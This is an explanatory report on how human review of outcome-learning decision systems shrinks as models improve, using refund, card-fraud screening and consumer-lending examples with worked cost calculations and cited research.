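# Human Oversight of Decision Systems That Learn from Outcomes, and Who Holds Control

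## Levels of human oversight and how learning from outcomes changes them

Organisations use software to make many routine decisions, such as whether to lend to an applicant, whether to let a card payment through, and how much stock to order. Some of this software follows rules that a person wrote. Other systems use outcome learning, which means they are trained or updated on the observed results of earlier decisions. For example, a lender records which past customers repaid, fits a statistical model to that record, and uses the model to score new applicants.

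An organisation that adopts such a system usually keeps people checking some of its decisions. The review share is the share of cases that a person decides or approves. As the model's predictions improve, fewer cases seem worth checking, and the review share falls. Control over the decisions also shifts, sometimes without anyone choosing this.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated decision. An online shop that refunds customers as soon as they report sending an item back, before the parcel arrives, can illustrate them. With a human in the loop, the software can recommend a refund, but a clerk must approve each one before the shop pays it. With a human on the loop, the software pays refunds automatically while a clerk watches and can step in to stop one. With a human out of the loop, the software pays and nobody reviews individual cases, though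 a manager may look at the monthly total. One shop can use all three at once, for example by refunding socks automatically and sending laptop refunds to a clerk. The threshold is the score at which a case passes from automatic decision to human review.

Grading automation by what it leaves for the person to do began in engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At the first level the person does everything. At the fifth the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, at the sixth it gives the person time to veto the action, and at the tenth it acts alone and may not report what it did. "In the loop" covers roughly the first five levels, and "on the loop" begins at the sixth. The scale grades one task at a time, but a shop with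 ten thousand refunds a week handles them at several levels, and learning from outcomes changes the share handled at each.

A person's place in the procedure also reveals little about what they can do there. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models the human as the oracle in an oracle machine, a program from the theory of computation that can pause, send a query to an outside source and continue with the answer. It distinguishes setups by how many queries have answers that can change the result, using route planning as an example. In trivial monitoring there are no such queries, and the person can only let the machine run or stop it, as when a driver accepts or rejects a single route. In an endpoint action, the machine sends one such query at the end and the person's answer is the result, as when the driver chooses among several routes. In an involved interaction,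 the person and the machine pass the work back and forth with no fixed limit on the number of queries, as when the driver settles the departure time, stops and type of road while the software plans the route.

A clerk at the refund desk who can only press "continue" or "halt" is in the loop, since no refund goes out without her, but this scheme classes her role as trivial monitoring. If she can set the amount herself, she performs an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, though they acknowledge that the more often person and machine exchange answers, the harder it becomes to trace an error to either. They call this trade-off unavoidable. They support it with a formal argument and illustrate it with a few accidents, so how much it matters in practice remains open.

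### How the system learns

The learning cycle has four steps: score, decision, outcome and retraining. When a customer asks a shop for a refund, for example, the model uses the item's price, the customer's past returns and the age of the account to estimate the chance that the goods will never come back. This estimate is the score. The software pays the refund if the score is below the threshold and otherwise passes the request to a clerk. Some weeks later, the shop records next to the score whether the goods came back. At retraining, the shop fits the model again with the new results included, so a slightly different model scores later requests. If a clerk refuses a request, the shop may never learn whether the goods would have come back. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels.

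As a model learns from more outcomes, it gets better at distinguishing honest customers from dishonest ones. A model with few outcomes gives many requests a middling score, and these doubtful requests go to clerks. With a long record, the model can give most of them a very low score and a few a high one, so fewer requests go to clerks even though customers are no more honest than before.

The pace of the learning cycle affects oversight. A locked model is trained on past outcomes and does not change while in use. A bank might fit a credit model to five years of repayments, freeze it, run it for two years and then replace it. Anyone who tests such a model tests the version that makes the decisions, and somebody has to approve its replacement. But customers change in the meantime, so the model's errors can increase until it is replaced. A system that updates itself every night adapts to these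 changes, but last month's test was of a model no longer in use. Fewer requests may also reach a clerk from one management meeting to the next, because the scores can shift while the managers' threshold stays fixed. A series of locked versions goes through the same cycle in larger steps, and someone could object at each release.

### The review rule

A short calculation shows why a cost-conscious organisation reviews less as its model improves. Let p be the chance that the system errs on a given case, L the cost of an error, c the cost of one review, and h the chance that the reviewer errs. If the organisation leaves the case to the system, it expects to lose pL. If it sends the case to a reviewer, it pays c for certain and expects to lose a further hL through the reviewer's mistakes. Automation is cheaper when

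pL < c + hL

and division by L turns this into the review rule:

automate when p < c/L + h

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop £200, a review takes £4 of a clerk's time, and the clerk errs in one case out of a hundred. Then c/L is 2%, h is 1%, and the threshold is 3%. A request with a 3% chance of error has an expected cost of £6 either way. If the software pays it, the cost is 3% of £200, and if the clerk reviews it, the cost is £4 plus 1% of £200.

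As the model learns from outcomes, the share of requests sent for review can fall even if the threshold, the costs and the clerk's skill stay the same. At the start, 3,000 of 10,000 requests score above the 3% threshold, so the review share is 30%. After a year of outcomes, only 800 score above it, and the review share is 8%.

In one set of scores that fits these figures, the original model gives 7,000 requests a 1% chance of being bad and 3,000 an 8% chance, which makes 310 bad requests in all. The software pays 70 of them without review, and the clerks, who make one error per hundred reviews, make 30 mistakes. The improved model puts 9,200 requests at 1% and refers the other 800, which include the remaining 218 bad requests, so more than a quarter of the requests clerks review are bad. The software now pays 92 bad refunds without review and the clerks make 8 mistakes, so the total is still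 100. The shop has saved £8,800 in reviewing, and the share of mistakes that occur in cases no clerk saw has risen from 70% to 92%.

The review share depends on the model and on the other quantities in the rule, which people choose or measure. The threshold changes with those quantities.

| Setting | L | c | h | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £200 | £4 | 1% | 3% |
| Managers count an error as twice as costly | £400 | £4 | 1% | 2% |
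| Clerks grow careless | £200 | £4 | 5% | 7% |
| Shop pays for slower, careful reviews | £200 | £6 | 1% | 4% |

Suppose the managers decide that a bad refund also encourages other people to cheat, and raise L to £400. Every request that scores between 2% and 3% then goes back to a clerk, although the software is no worse than before. The people who set the costs therefore determine what share of requests clerks review. A finance department that counts only the lost goods will set a lower L than a fraud team that also counts the imitators, so clerks will review fewer requests.

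If clerks hurry and their error rate, h, reaches 5%, the threshold for review rises to 7%, and some requests that used to deserve a second look no longer do. Careless reviewing then becomes a reason to review less, but the arithmetic supports reviewing more carefully equally well. Including the cost of the clerk's errors, a careless £4 review costs £14, whereas a careful £6 review with one error in a hundred costs £8. However, a manager sees the cost of review, c, on the payroll every month, but learns h only by paying someone to check the clerks' work.

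### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only one kind of error and assigns it a single loss, L, which the organisation sets. Decisions about people can usually be wrong in two ways. A lender, for example, can approve someone who defaults or refuse someone who would have repaid. The lender bears the loss from a default, but most of the harm of a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant, and the rule counts that harm as zero unless someone includes it in L. The law may also entitle a person to a human review even when the review costs more than it saves.

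The organisation does not observe p, only the model's estimate of it, and a request that the model wrongly scores as safe is never sent to anyone who could notice the mistake. The usual protection is an audit sample, a random set of cases that are checked regardless of their score. The rule would never include one, because it compares the cost of each check only with the expected saving on that case. Checking a request with a 1% chance of error costs the shop £6 and saves an average of £2. The check is worth its cost because of what it reveals about all the other requests with the same score, which the formula leaves out.

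Unlike a clerk's scattered mistakes, a fault in the model repeats in every case of the same type, so many errors can also occur at once. If a change in the courier's tracking codes leads the software to misread a whole class of parcels, it can get 2,000 refunds wrong in one afternoon. The calculation doesn't account for this because it considers each case separately.

Finally, p is meaningful only where people can agree afterwards that a decision was wrong. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, treats this as a separate dimension. It sorts decisions by risk, which is close to L, and by ambiguity, meaning how unclear the data leave the answer. It advises companies to automate decisions when both are low. When only risk is high, it advises people to set guardrails and handle the exceptions.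 When only ambiguity is high, staff and software can experiment together. When both are high, executives should lead, with the software in support.

The briefing also divides a decision into framing it, acting on it and learning from it, and assigns an owner to the learning. In routine work, the software learns on its own while a human process owner watches for patterns. In costly but clear-cut work, a named risk owner has the authority to change the system. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, had more than fifty AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) in operation in early 2026. It requires each agent to have a named business owner before it goes into use. The chief financial officer, for example, owned an agent that reconciles accounts.

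This advice rests on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies and does not compare firms that follow the scheme with firms that do not. It defines risk by financial, operational and reputational impact on the company, so, like the review rule, it leaves out losses to others. One of its examples also shows the review share falling. Marketing teams at One New Zealand check the customer lists that an agent draws up before they launch a campaign, and they may give the agent more autonomy as their confidence grows, whereas the review rule relies on a measured p.

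### Reviewers who stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Chiodo and colleagues list it with fatigue and lack of courage among the failures of the human component. It does more damage than a simple rise in h, because a biased reviewer errs on the same cases as the software. Let d be the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, and suppose the reviewer adds none. A review then costs c + (1 − d)pL, and automation is cheaper when p is below c/(dL). With the shop's figures, the threshold is 2% for a clerk who catches every error, 4% for one who catches half, and 20% for one who catches a tenth. A shop whose clerks catch only a tenth would save money by ending nearly all review, because its reviews catch so few errors and not because its software is good.

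Researchers who study industrial control rooms have long asked why competent people stop checking. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, described results of automation that are the opposite of what its designers expect. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the hard tasks that remain. The operators then lose the practice that made them good at those tasks. A former expert who has spent months watching a screen may now be inexperienced, yet she has to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have.

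Operators lose attention as well as skill. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing them. If an organisation installed the software because it decides better than people do, even an attentive person has no good standard for judging its individual decisions. Bainbridge ended with the irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

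Bainbridge had in mind processes that someone must stabilise within seconds or minutes, and a clerk at a refund desk or a loan office usually has longer. In the worked example, more than a quarter of the requests that still reach a clerk are bad, so she has something to find. Staying attentive is harder for a person on the loop, who watches a long stream of payments that are nearly all correct. The loss of skill affects both. A clerk who sees only the 800 strangest requests forgets what the ordinary ones look like, and a new clerk never learns. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design, and holds that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability even though their own solutions depend on it.

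A fatal accident in March 2018, which Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct from the American crash investigation, has most of these elements. Uber was testing a self-driving car with an employee at the wheel to watch and take over if necessary. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had described jobs of this type as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the driver. Its sensors detected a pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. The driver, who had been looking down for about six seconds, received her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, despite allegations of flawed technology and a poor safety culture at Uber.

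### Where control goes

When a person keeps the right to decide but stops deciding, someone or something else is in control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists terms for this. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. In their model of bosses and subordinates, information links the two.

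The model has a principal, for instance a chief executive, and an agent, for instance a division manager, who must choose a project without knowing at the outset what each project is worth. With probability E the principal does the work of finding out and picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she knows nothing. If the agent has found out, which happens with probability e, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. His favourite is worth to her, on average, a fraction α of what hers would be. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

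EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the principal's preferred project is worth 100 to her (B), the agent's preferred project is also hers with probability 0.8 (α), and the agent is always informed. A principal who investigates 90% of the time expects 98, and one who investigates 10% of the time expects 82. Moving from the first level to the second gives up real authority in eight more cases out of ten but loses only 16 points, which she may think worthwhile if investigation is tiring or expensive. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that lead principals to give up real authority, and both are common on a review desk. A clerk who may refuse any refund but has only forty seconds to review each one is like the uninformed principal.

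Applying the model to software requires care. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), a working paper on workplace design, assigns potential formal authority to an AI system with superior information and real authority to the worker's judgement. This reverses the 1997 definitions, under which superior information brings real authority, while formal authority stays where a contract or law has put it. The paper's literature review is more useful because it shows how little evidence exists. Of the 120 studies it covers, 14 bear directly on who holds authority over decisions.

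A more basic difference is that Aghion and Tirole's agent has interests of his own, which is why his favourite project differs from the principal's, whereas a refund model has only the objective that people gave it. Any gap between its recommendations and the clerk's judgement reflects their choices about which outcome to predict, which records to train on and where to set the threshold. The real authority that the clerk loses therefore goes largely to the people who made those choices.

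Research on public administration had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) begins with the caseworker, an official who deals with citizens individually and has discretion over what they receive. Its main example is the Dutch student grant system, where officials once knew many of their applicants, phoned them to ask how they were doing, and guessed the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

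From the mid-1960s, computers took over the work in steps, and at each step the agency had to write a fixed rule for something that officials had previously judged. Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still meet citizens but fill in templates and follow decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, most caseworkers are gone, and the key people are system analysts and software designers.

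Applicants benefited from automation, since a program that applies the same rule to everyone does not cut a student's grant for owning a needle and thread. Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had brought the implementation of the law close to perfection, but they were concerned about the system designers who now held discretion. Over a century, Continental legal systems had come to control caseworkers through a superior's signature, an internal objection procedure and appeal to a court. Those controls apply to individual decisions, and a designer who settles how the program treats a whole class of families makes no individual decision that anyone could appeal. In 2020, Zouridis et al. returned to the subject with two newer case studies and asked whether large administrative organisations had entered a further phase, with new questions about checks and accountability.

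The grants program that Bovens and Zouridis described ran on written rules that a lawyer could read. When a system learns from outcomes, its designers choose the outcome, the data and how heavily to weigh each kind of error. Fitting the model to the data then produces the rule, which may change when the model is refitted. Part of the discretion that had moved from caseworkers to designers therefore moves into records of past cases, which nobody wrote as policy.

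### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to each of the eight cases that follow, from card payments to a programming assistant.

1. **What outcome does the system learn from, and how often does its operator update it?** A repaid loan or an undisputed payment is a substitute for a good decision, and some substitutes are poor ones. The interval between updates determines whether anyone has an occasion to object.
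2. **What share of cases still reaches a person?** The figure needs a companion, the rate of overrides, in which a person replaces the system's decision with their own. A review share of 100% with hardly any overrides may mean an excellent system or a rubber stamp.
3. **Who sets the objective and the threshold?** This includes whoever put a price on an error, and whose losses that price counts.
4. **Who answers for errors?** The person whose name is on the decision may be the reviewer, who had forty seconds, while the people who chose the objective work in another department or for a supplier.

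## Card-fraud screening: when a system may decide without review

The first of the eight cases is fraud screening for online card payments. Software approves or declines nearly all of these payments without human review, and evidence of whether it was right arrives weeks later or never. The review rule depends on the system's chance of error. Estimating that chance takes time and analysts' work, so whoever pays for that work influences how much the software may decide alone.

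### The path of a payment

An online shop can't inspect the buyer's card, and it normally bears the loss if a thief used it. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, describe a screening system of the kind they worked on at Microsoft. A model turns details such as the product, the amount and the device into a risk score. The time limit is typically between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds, and if the model exceeds it, the payment generally goes through.

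Two thresholds then divide the fraud scores. Suppose a shop sets them at 5% and 90%. The software approves an order for headphones that scores 0.5%, rejects an order that scores 95%, and sends an order for a £900 laptop to a new address, which scores 20%, to an analyst. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how this worked in Microsoft's online sales. The bank that issued the card also had to authorise every payment that the software approved. A payment marked for review needed the bank's authorisation and then an analyst's approval. Analysts therefore decided only on payments with scores in the middle band.

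Few published sources report what share of card payments people review. One that does is *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018), which uses 12 million transactions from Worldline, a European payments company, or about 200,000 a day. Costs and the way the work was organised limited investigators to checking 100 cards a day, which the paper puts at roughly 0.2% of the data. A hundred in 200,000 is 0.05%, so the higher figure presumably counts several payments per card. That figure also covers checks on cards, a looser form of oversight than approving each payment before it takes effect.

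That figure is eight years old, and the pressure since then has been to automate more. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) draws on a merchant survey of 1,278 professionals in 37 countries (Merchant Risk Council, 2026). Of the fraud managers asked, 52% expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. More automation was among their five most common plans for improvement.

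### Why the outcomes mislead

These systems learn mainly from chargebacks, in which the bank returns a payment to a cardholder who disputes it. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual chargeback delay at nearly a month. It also lists two kinds of wrong label, which arise when cardholders never notice a theft or when they dispute a payment because they disliked the goods.

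Li and colleagues describe a Microsoft database that marked every payment as not fraudulent until a chargeback arrived, so the record always understated recent fraud. If 50 of last week's 10,000 payments were fraudulent and cardholders have reported 10 so far, the record shows a fraud rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%. A payment's outcome is mature once the time for disputes has passed. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that labels for fraudulent payments come quickly, while most labels for genuine payments come only after a fixed waiting period. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a "blind period" and points out that fraudsters exploit it by changing their methods.

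A blocked payment can never lead to a dispute, so waiting will not reveal whether it was fraudulent. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" for this kind of gap in 2017. Stripe, a payment processor that sells a screening tool called Radar, warns merchants that they cannot know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. If a model wrongly refuses every customer of one small bank, its record shows no mistakes among them. Retraining can make this worse, because a model that treats its past refusals as proven fraud will learn to repeat them. Mao and colleagues list the system's own rejections among the signals it can learn from, but warn about their reliability. Staff who override a system create a similar gap, because no one sees the outcome of the system's own choice.

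Analysts label payments within minutes or hours, but only the payments that reach them. In the Worldline data these were the riskiest ones, and Carcillo and colleagues warn that training a model only on them gives it an unrepresentative sample of honest customers. Analysts' judgement also changes. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft's analysts refused more payments when reports of fraud had recently risen and fewer when those reports had fallen. The analysts also found fraud harder to spot when few fraudulent payments reached them. A better model, which sends them fewer frauds, could therefore make them worse at detecting fraud.

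Designs differ in how often they retrain. In the Worldline experiments, the system retrained every day on new labels. To detect stolen cards, it combined two models, one fitted to old payments with settled outcomes and one to the investigators' latest findings. Mao and colleagues instead fed recent fraud rates into the model as inputs, so its scores could follow changes in fraud without constant retraining. Even between retrainings, such a model can score the same order differently from one week to the next.

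### Audit samples and the 3/n rule

The shop can get some of the missing evidence by auditing a sample of the payments that the software approves without human review. An analyst checks each sampled payment, for example by contacting the cardholder. The shop could also wait and count the approved payments that nobody disputes. This costs nothing, but it counts every unnoticed theft as an honest sale. An audit can catch these thefts and usually gives an answer sooner. The sample must be random because checking only the highest-scoring payments would reveal little about the low-scoring ones, which make up most of the business.

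A short calculation shows how many audits the shop needs. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random payments contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 300 audited cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean cases, all with mature outcomes. At 50 audits a day, that takes 60 days. If the shop then waits 90 days for disputes, it has its answer after five months, and its oldest cases are by then five months old.

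A single error raises the number of cases needed from 3,000 to about 4,740, and good systems often make one. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, the chance of 3,000 cases without an error is only 22%. A shop therefore needs a much better system than the limit requires, or a much larger sample, before it can expect to pass.

Audits also take analysts away from likely fraud. When Carcillo and colleagues gave 5 of the 100 daily checks to randomly chosen payments, detection fell significantly. About one payment in 500 in their data was fraudulent, so five random checks a day find a fraud roughly once in a hundred days. By contrast, nearly 62% of cards with scores above 0.99 were fraudulent. The method that worked best kept all the checks on the riskiest payments and added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data each day, labelled as genuine. This improved precision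 among the top hundred alerts by 5.84%. But the method assumes that unchecked payments are genuine, which an audit is meant to test, so it can improve the ranking of alerts without revealing the fraud the system misses.

### Approving a few doubtful payments

The corresponding remedy for blocked payments is to let a few through on purpose. Suppose a shop blocks 10,000 payments a month, approves a random 100 of them and waits for the disputes. If 80 end in a chargeback, about 20% of the payments it blocks, or 2,000 a month, come from honest customers. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,300 to 2,900. When the shop retrains its model, it counts each of the 100 approved payments 100 times, because each represents 100 blocked payments.

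At £50 a payment, the 80 frauds cost the shop £4,000. It can limit the loss by excluding orders above £200, but it then learns nothing about large orders. Analysts can sometimes avoid the loss by contacting the cardholder about a blocked payment, but only if they have the real cardholder's details and not the thief's. There is little public evidence on how often payment companies deliberately approve doubtful payments. They have little incentive to do so, because the loss from each approved fraud appears in the accounts and the sale lost through a wrongful refusal does not.

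### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold sends an analyst every payment in a band of scores, whether or not the analyst is good at judging that kind of payment. Learning to defer trains the system to predict when the analyst would do better. Mozannar and Sontag proposed an influential version in 2020. The organisation first collects cases that record the model's prediction, the analyst's decision and the true outcome. It then fits a rule that estimates whether the model or the analyst is more likely to be wrong on each new case. The rule sends the case to the analyst only if the analyst's advantage is worth the cost of the review. In the review rule, the analyst's error rate, h, now varies from case to case.

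The benefit of review can differ greatly between types of fraud. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant bank transfers, assumes that an analyst refuses 85% of fraudulent transfers made by someone who has taken over an account, because the unfamiliar device leaves traces. It assumes 55% when a fraudster has tricked the victim into authorising the transfer. On these assumptions, if a suspected takeover and a suspected trick each have a 20% chance of being fraud, a review cuts the chance of missed fraud to 3% for the takeover but only to 9% for the trick. An analyst with time for one should therefore review the suspected takeover. The simulator also assumes a median review time of six minutes.

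Learning to defer also depends on the evidence that screening does not produce. To learn where analysts do better, the system needs their decisions on many kinds of payment, including easy ones they normally never see. It therefore has to send them some of those payments at random, as in an audit sample. The rule can also go out of date, since analysts become stricter or laxer in response to news about fraud.

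### Permission that depends on fresh evidence

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, August 2026) presents a framework that separates a model's confidence from its permission to act. The framework sends a payment to an analyst whenever recent evidence does not support automating payments like it, even if the model's confidence is high.

The method starts from a model that does not change and up to 40 candidate thresholds each for approving and for blocking. A fixed percentage of all payments, drawn at random, forms the audit sample. In each period, the procedure takes the audits with mature outcomes and calculates an upper bound, U, on the error rate below each candidate approval threshold (or above each blocking threshold). It then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If a is the average age of the outcomes, s is the fastest rate at which the error rate could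 have risen, and M is the highest error rate that the managers accept, the software may act alone when

U + s × a ≤ M

The procedure picks the widest range that passes, and analysts decide everything else.

The allowance is necessary because records cannot show what has happened since the last mature outcome. Two shops can have identical records up to today, even if every payment since then is honest at one, while at the other fraudsters found a gap this morning and are making every payment the software approves. Any rule that relies on the records alone will treat the shops alike, so it cannot guarantee today's error rate at both. Deng proves this in general and concludes that someone must state in advance how fast the error rate can rise.

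Old evidence and repeated testing both increase the number of audits required. If the limit is 0.1% and the allowance for the age of the evidence takes up half of it, the audit needs about 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. Trying 40 thresholds raises the risk that one passes by luck, so the procedure divides the 5% chance of a false pass among all the thresholds and periods. Even with no allowance for age, the first period then requires about 7,900 clean cases.

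Deng tested the procedure on historical data from e-commerce payments, two days of European card payments, and Bitcoin transactions. The datasets contain no real audits, so Deng simulated the random draws and the delay before outcomes arrived. The main results assume that the error rate does not rise with time (s = 0).

| Data | Limit on fraud among approved | Audit rate | Automated | Checked by a person | Actual fraud among approved |
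|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce payments | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

The automated and checked shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automated payments. On the first test day for e-commerce, the procedure had 6,643 mature audits, including 85 frauds, which gave an upper bound of 1.906%, just under the limit. The software approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they checked 24.4% of all payments that day. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

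More auditing first reduces the analysts' total work and then increases it. In one series of runs on e-commerce data, people checked 27.0% of payments at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at a 10% rate and 37.6% at a 30% rate. When there are too few audits, analysts must decide many payments because there isn't enough evidence to automate them, but at high rates the audits make up most of their work.

In both payment datasets, the procedure authorised only automatic approval, never automatic blocking. At the limits tested, every payment suspicious enough to refuse went to a person, whereas Stripe, for example, blocks high-risk payments by default.

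The procedure was no more efficient than simpler methods. A similar method with no allowance for age automated slightly more in all three datasets and needed 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points less review. Deng's method is useful for its guarantee, which depends on s, a value the managers choose. When s was 2.5% of the error limit per period, automation of e-commerce and card payments fell to 5.4%. At 10%, automation stopped in all three datasets. Deng also set the true error rate just above the limit and varied how much change the managers had declared. The procedure authorised unsafe automation in up to 99.96% of runs when they declared no change, up to 60.6% when they declared half the true change, and 4.1% when they declared all of it. The right value of s could not be determined from past data, because there were too few audits in the earlier periods to give useful bounds.

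The simulated delays were short, at three days for e-commerce and three hours for card payments, while a chargeback takes weeks. In the card data, at a 10% audit rate, the procedure could authorise some automation in 25.4% of periods with no delay but in only 2.9% with a seven-hour delay. The guarantee covers the number of frauds, not their value. In the European card data, the fraud rate among approved payments was about three times as high by value as by number. The datasets contain no analysts' decisions, so the study cannot show how analysts would behave or whether a company would save money.

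### When the queue decides

Deng counts reviews but does not model how long payments wait for one. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, July 2026) studies such waits. Its main example is customer service, and it mentions fraud review as another use. Requests of several types arrive one at a time, and the system decides whether to pay for an automated attempt. Requests that the software does not resolve join a queue for a single human agent. The system learns as it goes how often the software succeeds with each type and how quickly the agent works.

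The rule uses automation when the queue is long. It switches automation on when the number of waiting requests of the same type, multiplied by the cost of leaving one unfinished and by the software's estimated chance of success, reaches a set level, V. The estimates are deliberately optimistic so that the system keeps trying options it has little data on. The agent works on the type of request with the highest product of queue length, cost and service speed.

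The proof's setting would make V equal to 100 in the simulation of 10,000 requests. If the software resolves 82% of a request type and the cost weight is 2.3, automation starts when 54 requests are waiting. If it resolves 25% and the weight is 0.9, automation starts at 445. The same request can therefore go to a person on a quiet morning and to the software on a busy afternoon, so the share of requests that people review depends on staffing as well as on the model's quality.

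Montanari and colleagues prove that the extra loss per request from having to learn the rates, compared with the best policy that knows them from the start, shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows. In simulations with five types of request, averaged over 100 runs, their rule did better than always automating, never automating, and a version without the optimistic estimates. All the data were synthetic, and the model has only one human agent.

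A larger difficulty for fraud screening is that the model assumes the system sees at once when the software has failed and then sends the request to the agent. A wrongly approved payment looks like a success until the chargeback arrives. A fraud team that applied the rule without audits would overestimate the software's success rate and automate too much, most of all when analysts were busiest.

### Who controls the limits and the audits

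The people who set a few numbers largely control card screening. In Deng's scheme, risk managers choose the acceptable error rates, the confidence level and the allowance for change, while the operations team supplies the audit rate and the workload limit. A small merchant may choose none of these. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that, by default, the company blocks payments it rates as high risk, so a merchant who leaves the settings alone accepts Stripe's threshold.

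The audit budget matters as much as the threshold, and the effect of cutting it depends on what happens when evidence runs out. Under Deng's rule, a company that cuts its audits loses permission to automate, and the payments go back to analysts. If automation instead continues unless someone objects, the same cut leaves the software running and removes the evidence needed to object. A finance department trying to save money can then give the software more authority in practice without intending to.

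Analysts still decide the doubtful cases and carry out the audits. Their audit findings can stop the software from acting alone, although they do not choose the limits that those findings are measured against. This influence depends on analysts checking payments independently. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes a system based on a large language model that aims to automate most of a fraud investigation, including finding and documenting the evidence, partly because analysts face so many alerts. An analyst who audits a payment by reading a file prepared by such a system may miss whatever the system missed, and automation bias would then affect the audit as well as the original decision.

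Part of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the honest customer, as it does on a refused loan applicant. Customers can complain, and Mao and colleagues note that merchants can use customer service's final decisions to evaluate and improve the model. But Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* says that customers refused at checkout often do not try again, and those who shop elsewhere without complaining leave the merchant no record of the mistake.

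## Consumer lending: Upstart's automated loans and the SCHUFA ruling

Lenders can take years to learn whether a borrower will repay a personal loan, whereas card fraud normally comes to light within a few months. They have nonetheless automated much of the lending decision. Upstart, a Californian company founded in 2012, supplies a model that assesses borrowers for more than 100 American banks and credit unions, and its staff take no part in more than nine in ten of the resulting loans. In Europe, a dispute over SCHUFA, a German credit agency, raised the question of which company makes the decision when one calculates a score and another acts on it.

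### How Upstart's model learns from repayments

Upstart's model learns from whether past borrowers repaid. In a submission to American bank regulators, Upstart (2021) said it chooses variables for their ability to predict default. It releases the model in numbered versions, and in its 2024 annual report it credited Model 18 with raising the dollar value of its lending by more than 15% over the previous model. A model that better distinguishes good risks from bad approves acceptable borrowers whom the earlier version refused, so an improvement can mean more lending as well as fewer defaults.

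Repayment is a narrow measure of a good loan, because a borrower who repays by falling behind on the rent counts as a success. Applicants whom the model refuses leave no repayment record, a problem known as selective labels. Upstart holds some loans for research and development, which its accounts list as "R&D loans". These can supply some of the missing evidence if they go to people the model would otherwise turn down.

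### What counts as a fully automated loan

Upstart publishes the percentage of its loans that are fully automated. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 define this as the number of loans completed "with no human involvement required by the Company", divided by the number of loans made (Upstart, 2026). For personal loans, the measure covers the process from the first rate request to the payment of the money. For car loans it covers the process only up to approval, so any work that staff do afterwards doesn't count. The measure excludes Cash Line, a revolving credit line, because customers can draw on it repeatedly after one approval.

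The earliest figure in the table comes from an article on Harvard D3, a Harvard University site. The others come from Upstart's *2021 Annual Report*, its 2024 report, its latest quarterly results, and two articles by the payments news site PYMNTS, *Upstart Says Automated Credit Origination Process Draws ‘Best Borrowers’* (2024) and *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* (2025).

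| Period | Loans covered | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to April 2019 | Loans made through the platform | 67% |
| 2021 | 1,314,591 loans | 69% |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | Unsecured loans | 89% |
| 2024 | 697,092 loans | 91% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Loans made in the quarter | 91% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Loans other than Cash Line | More than 90% |

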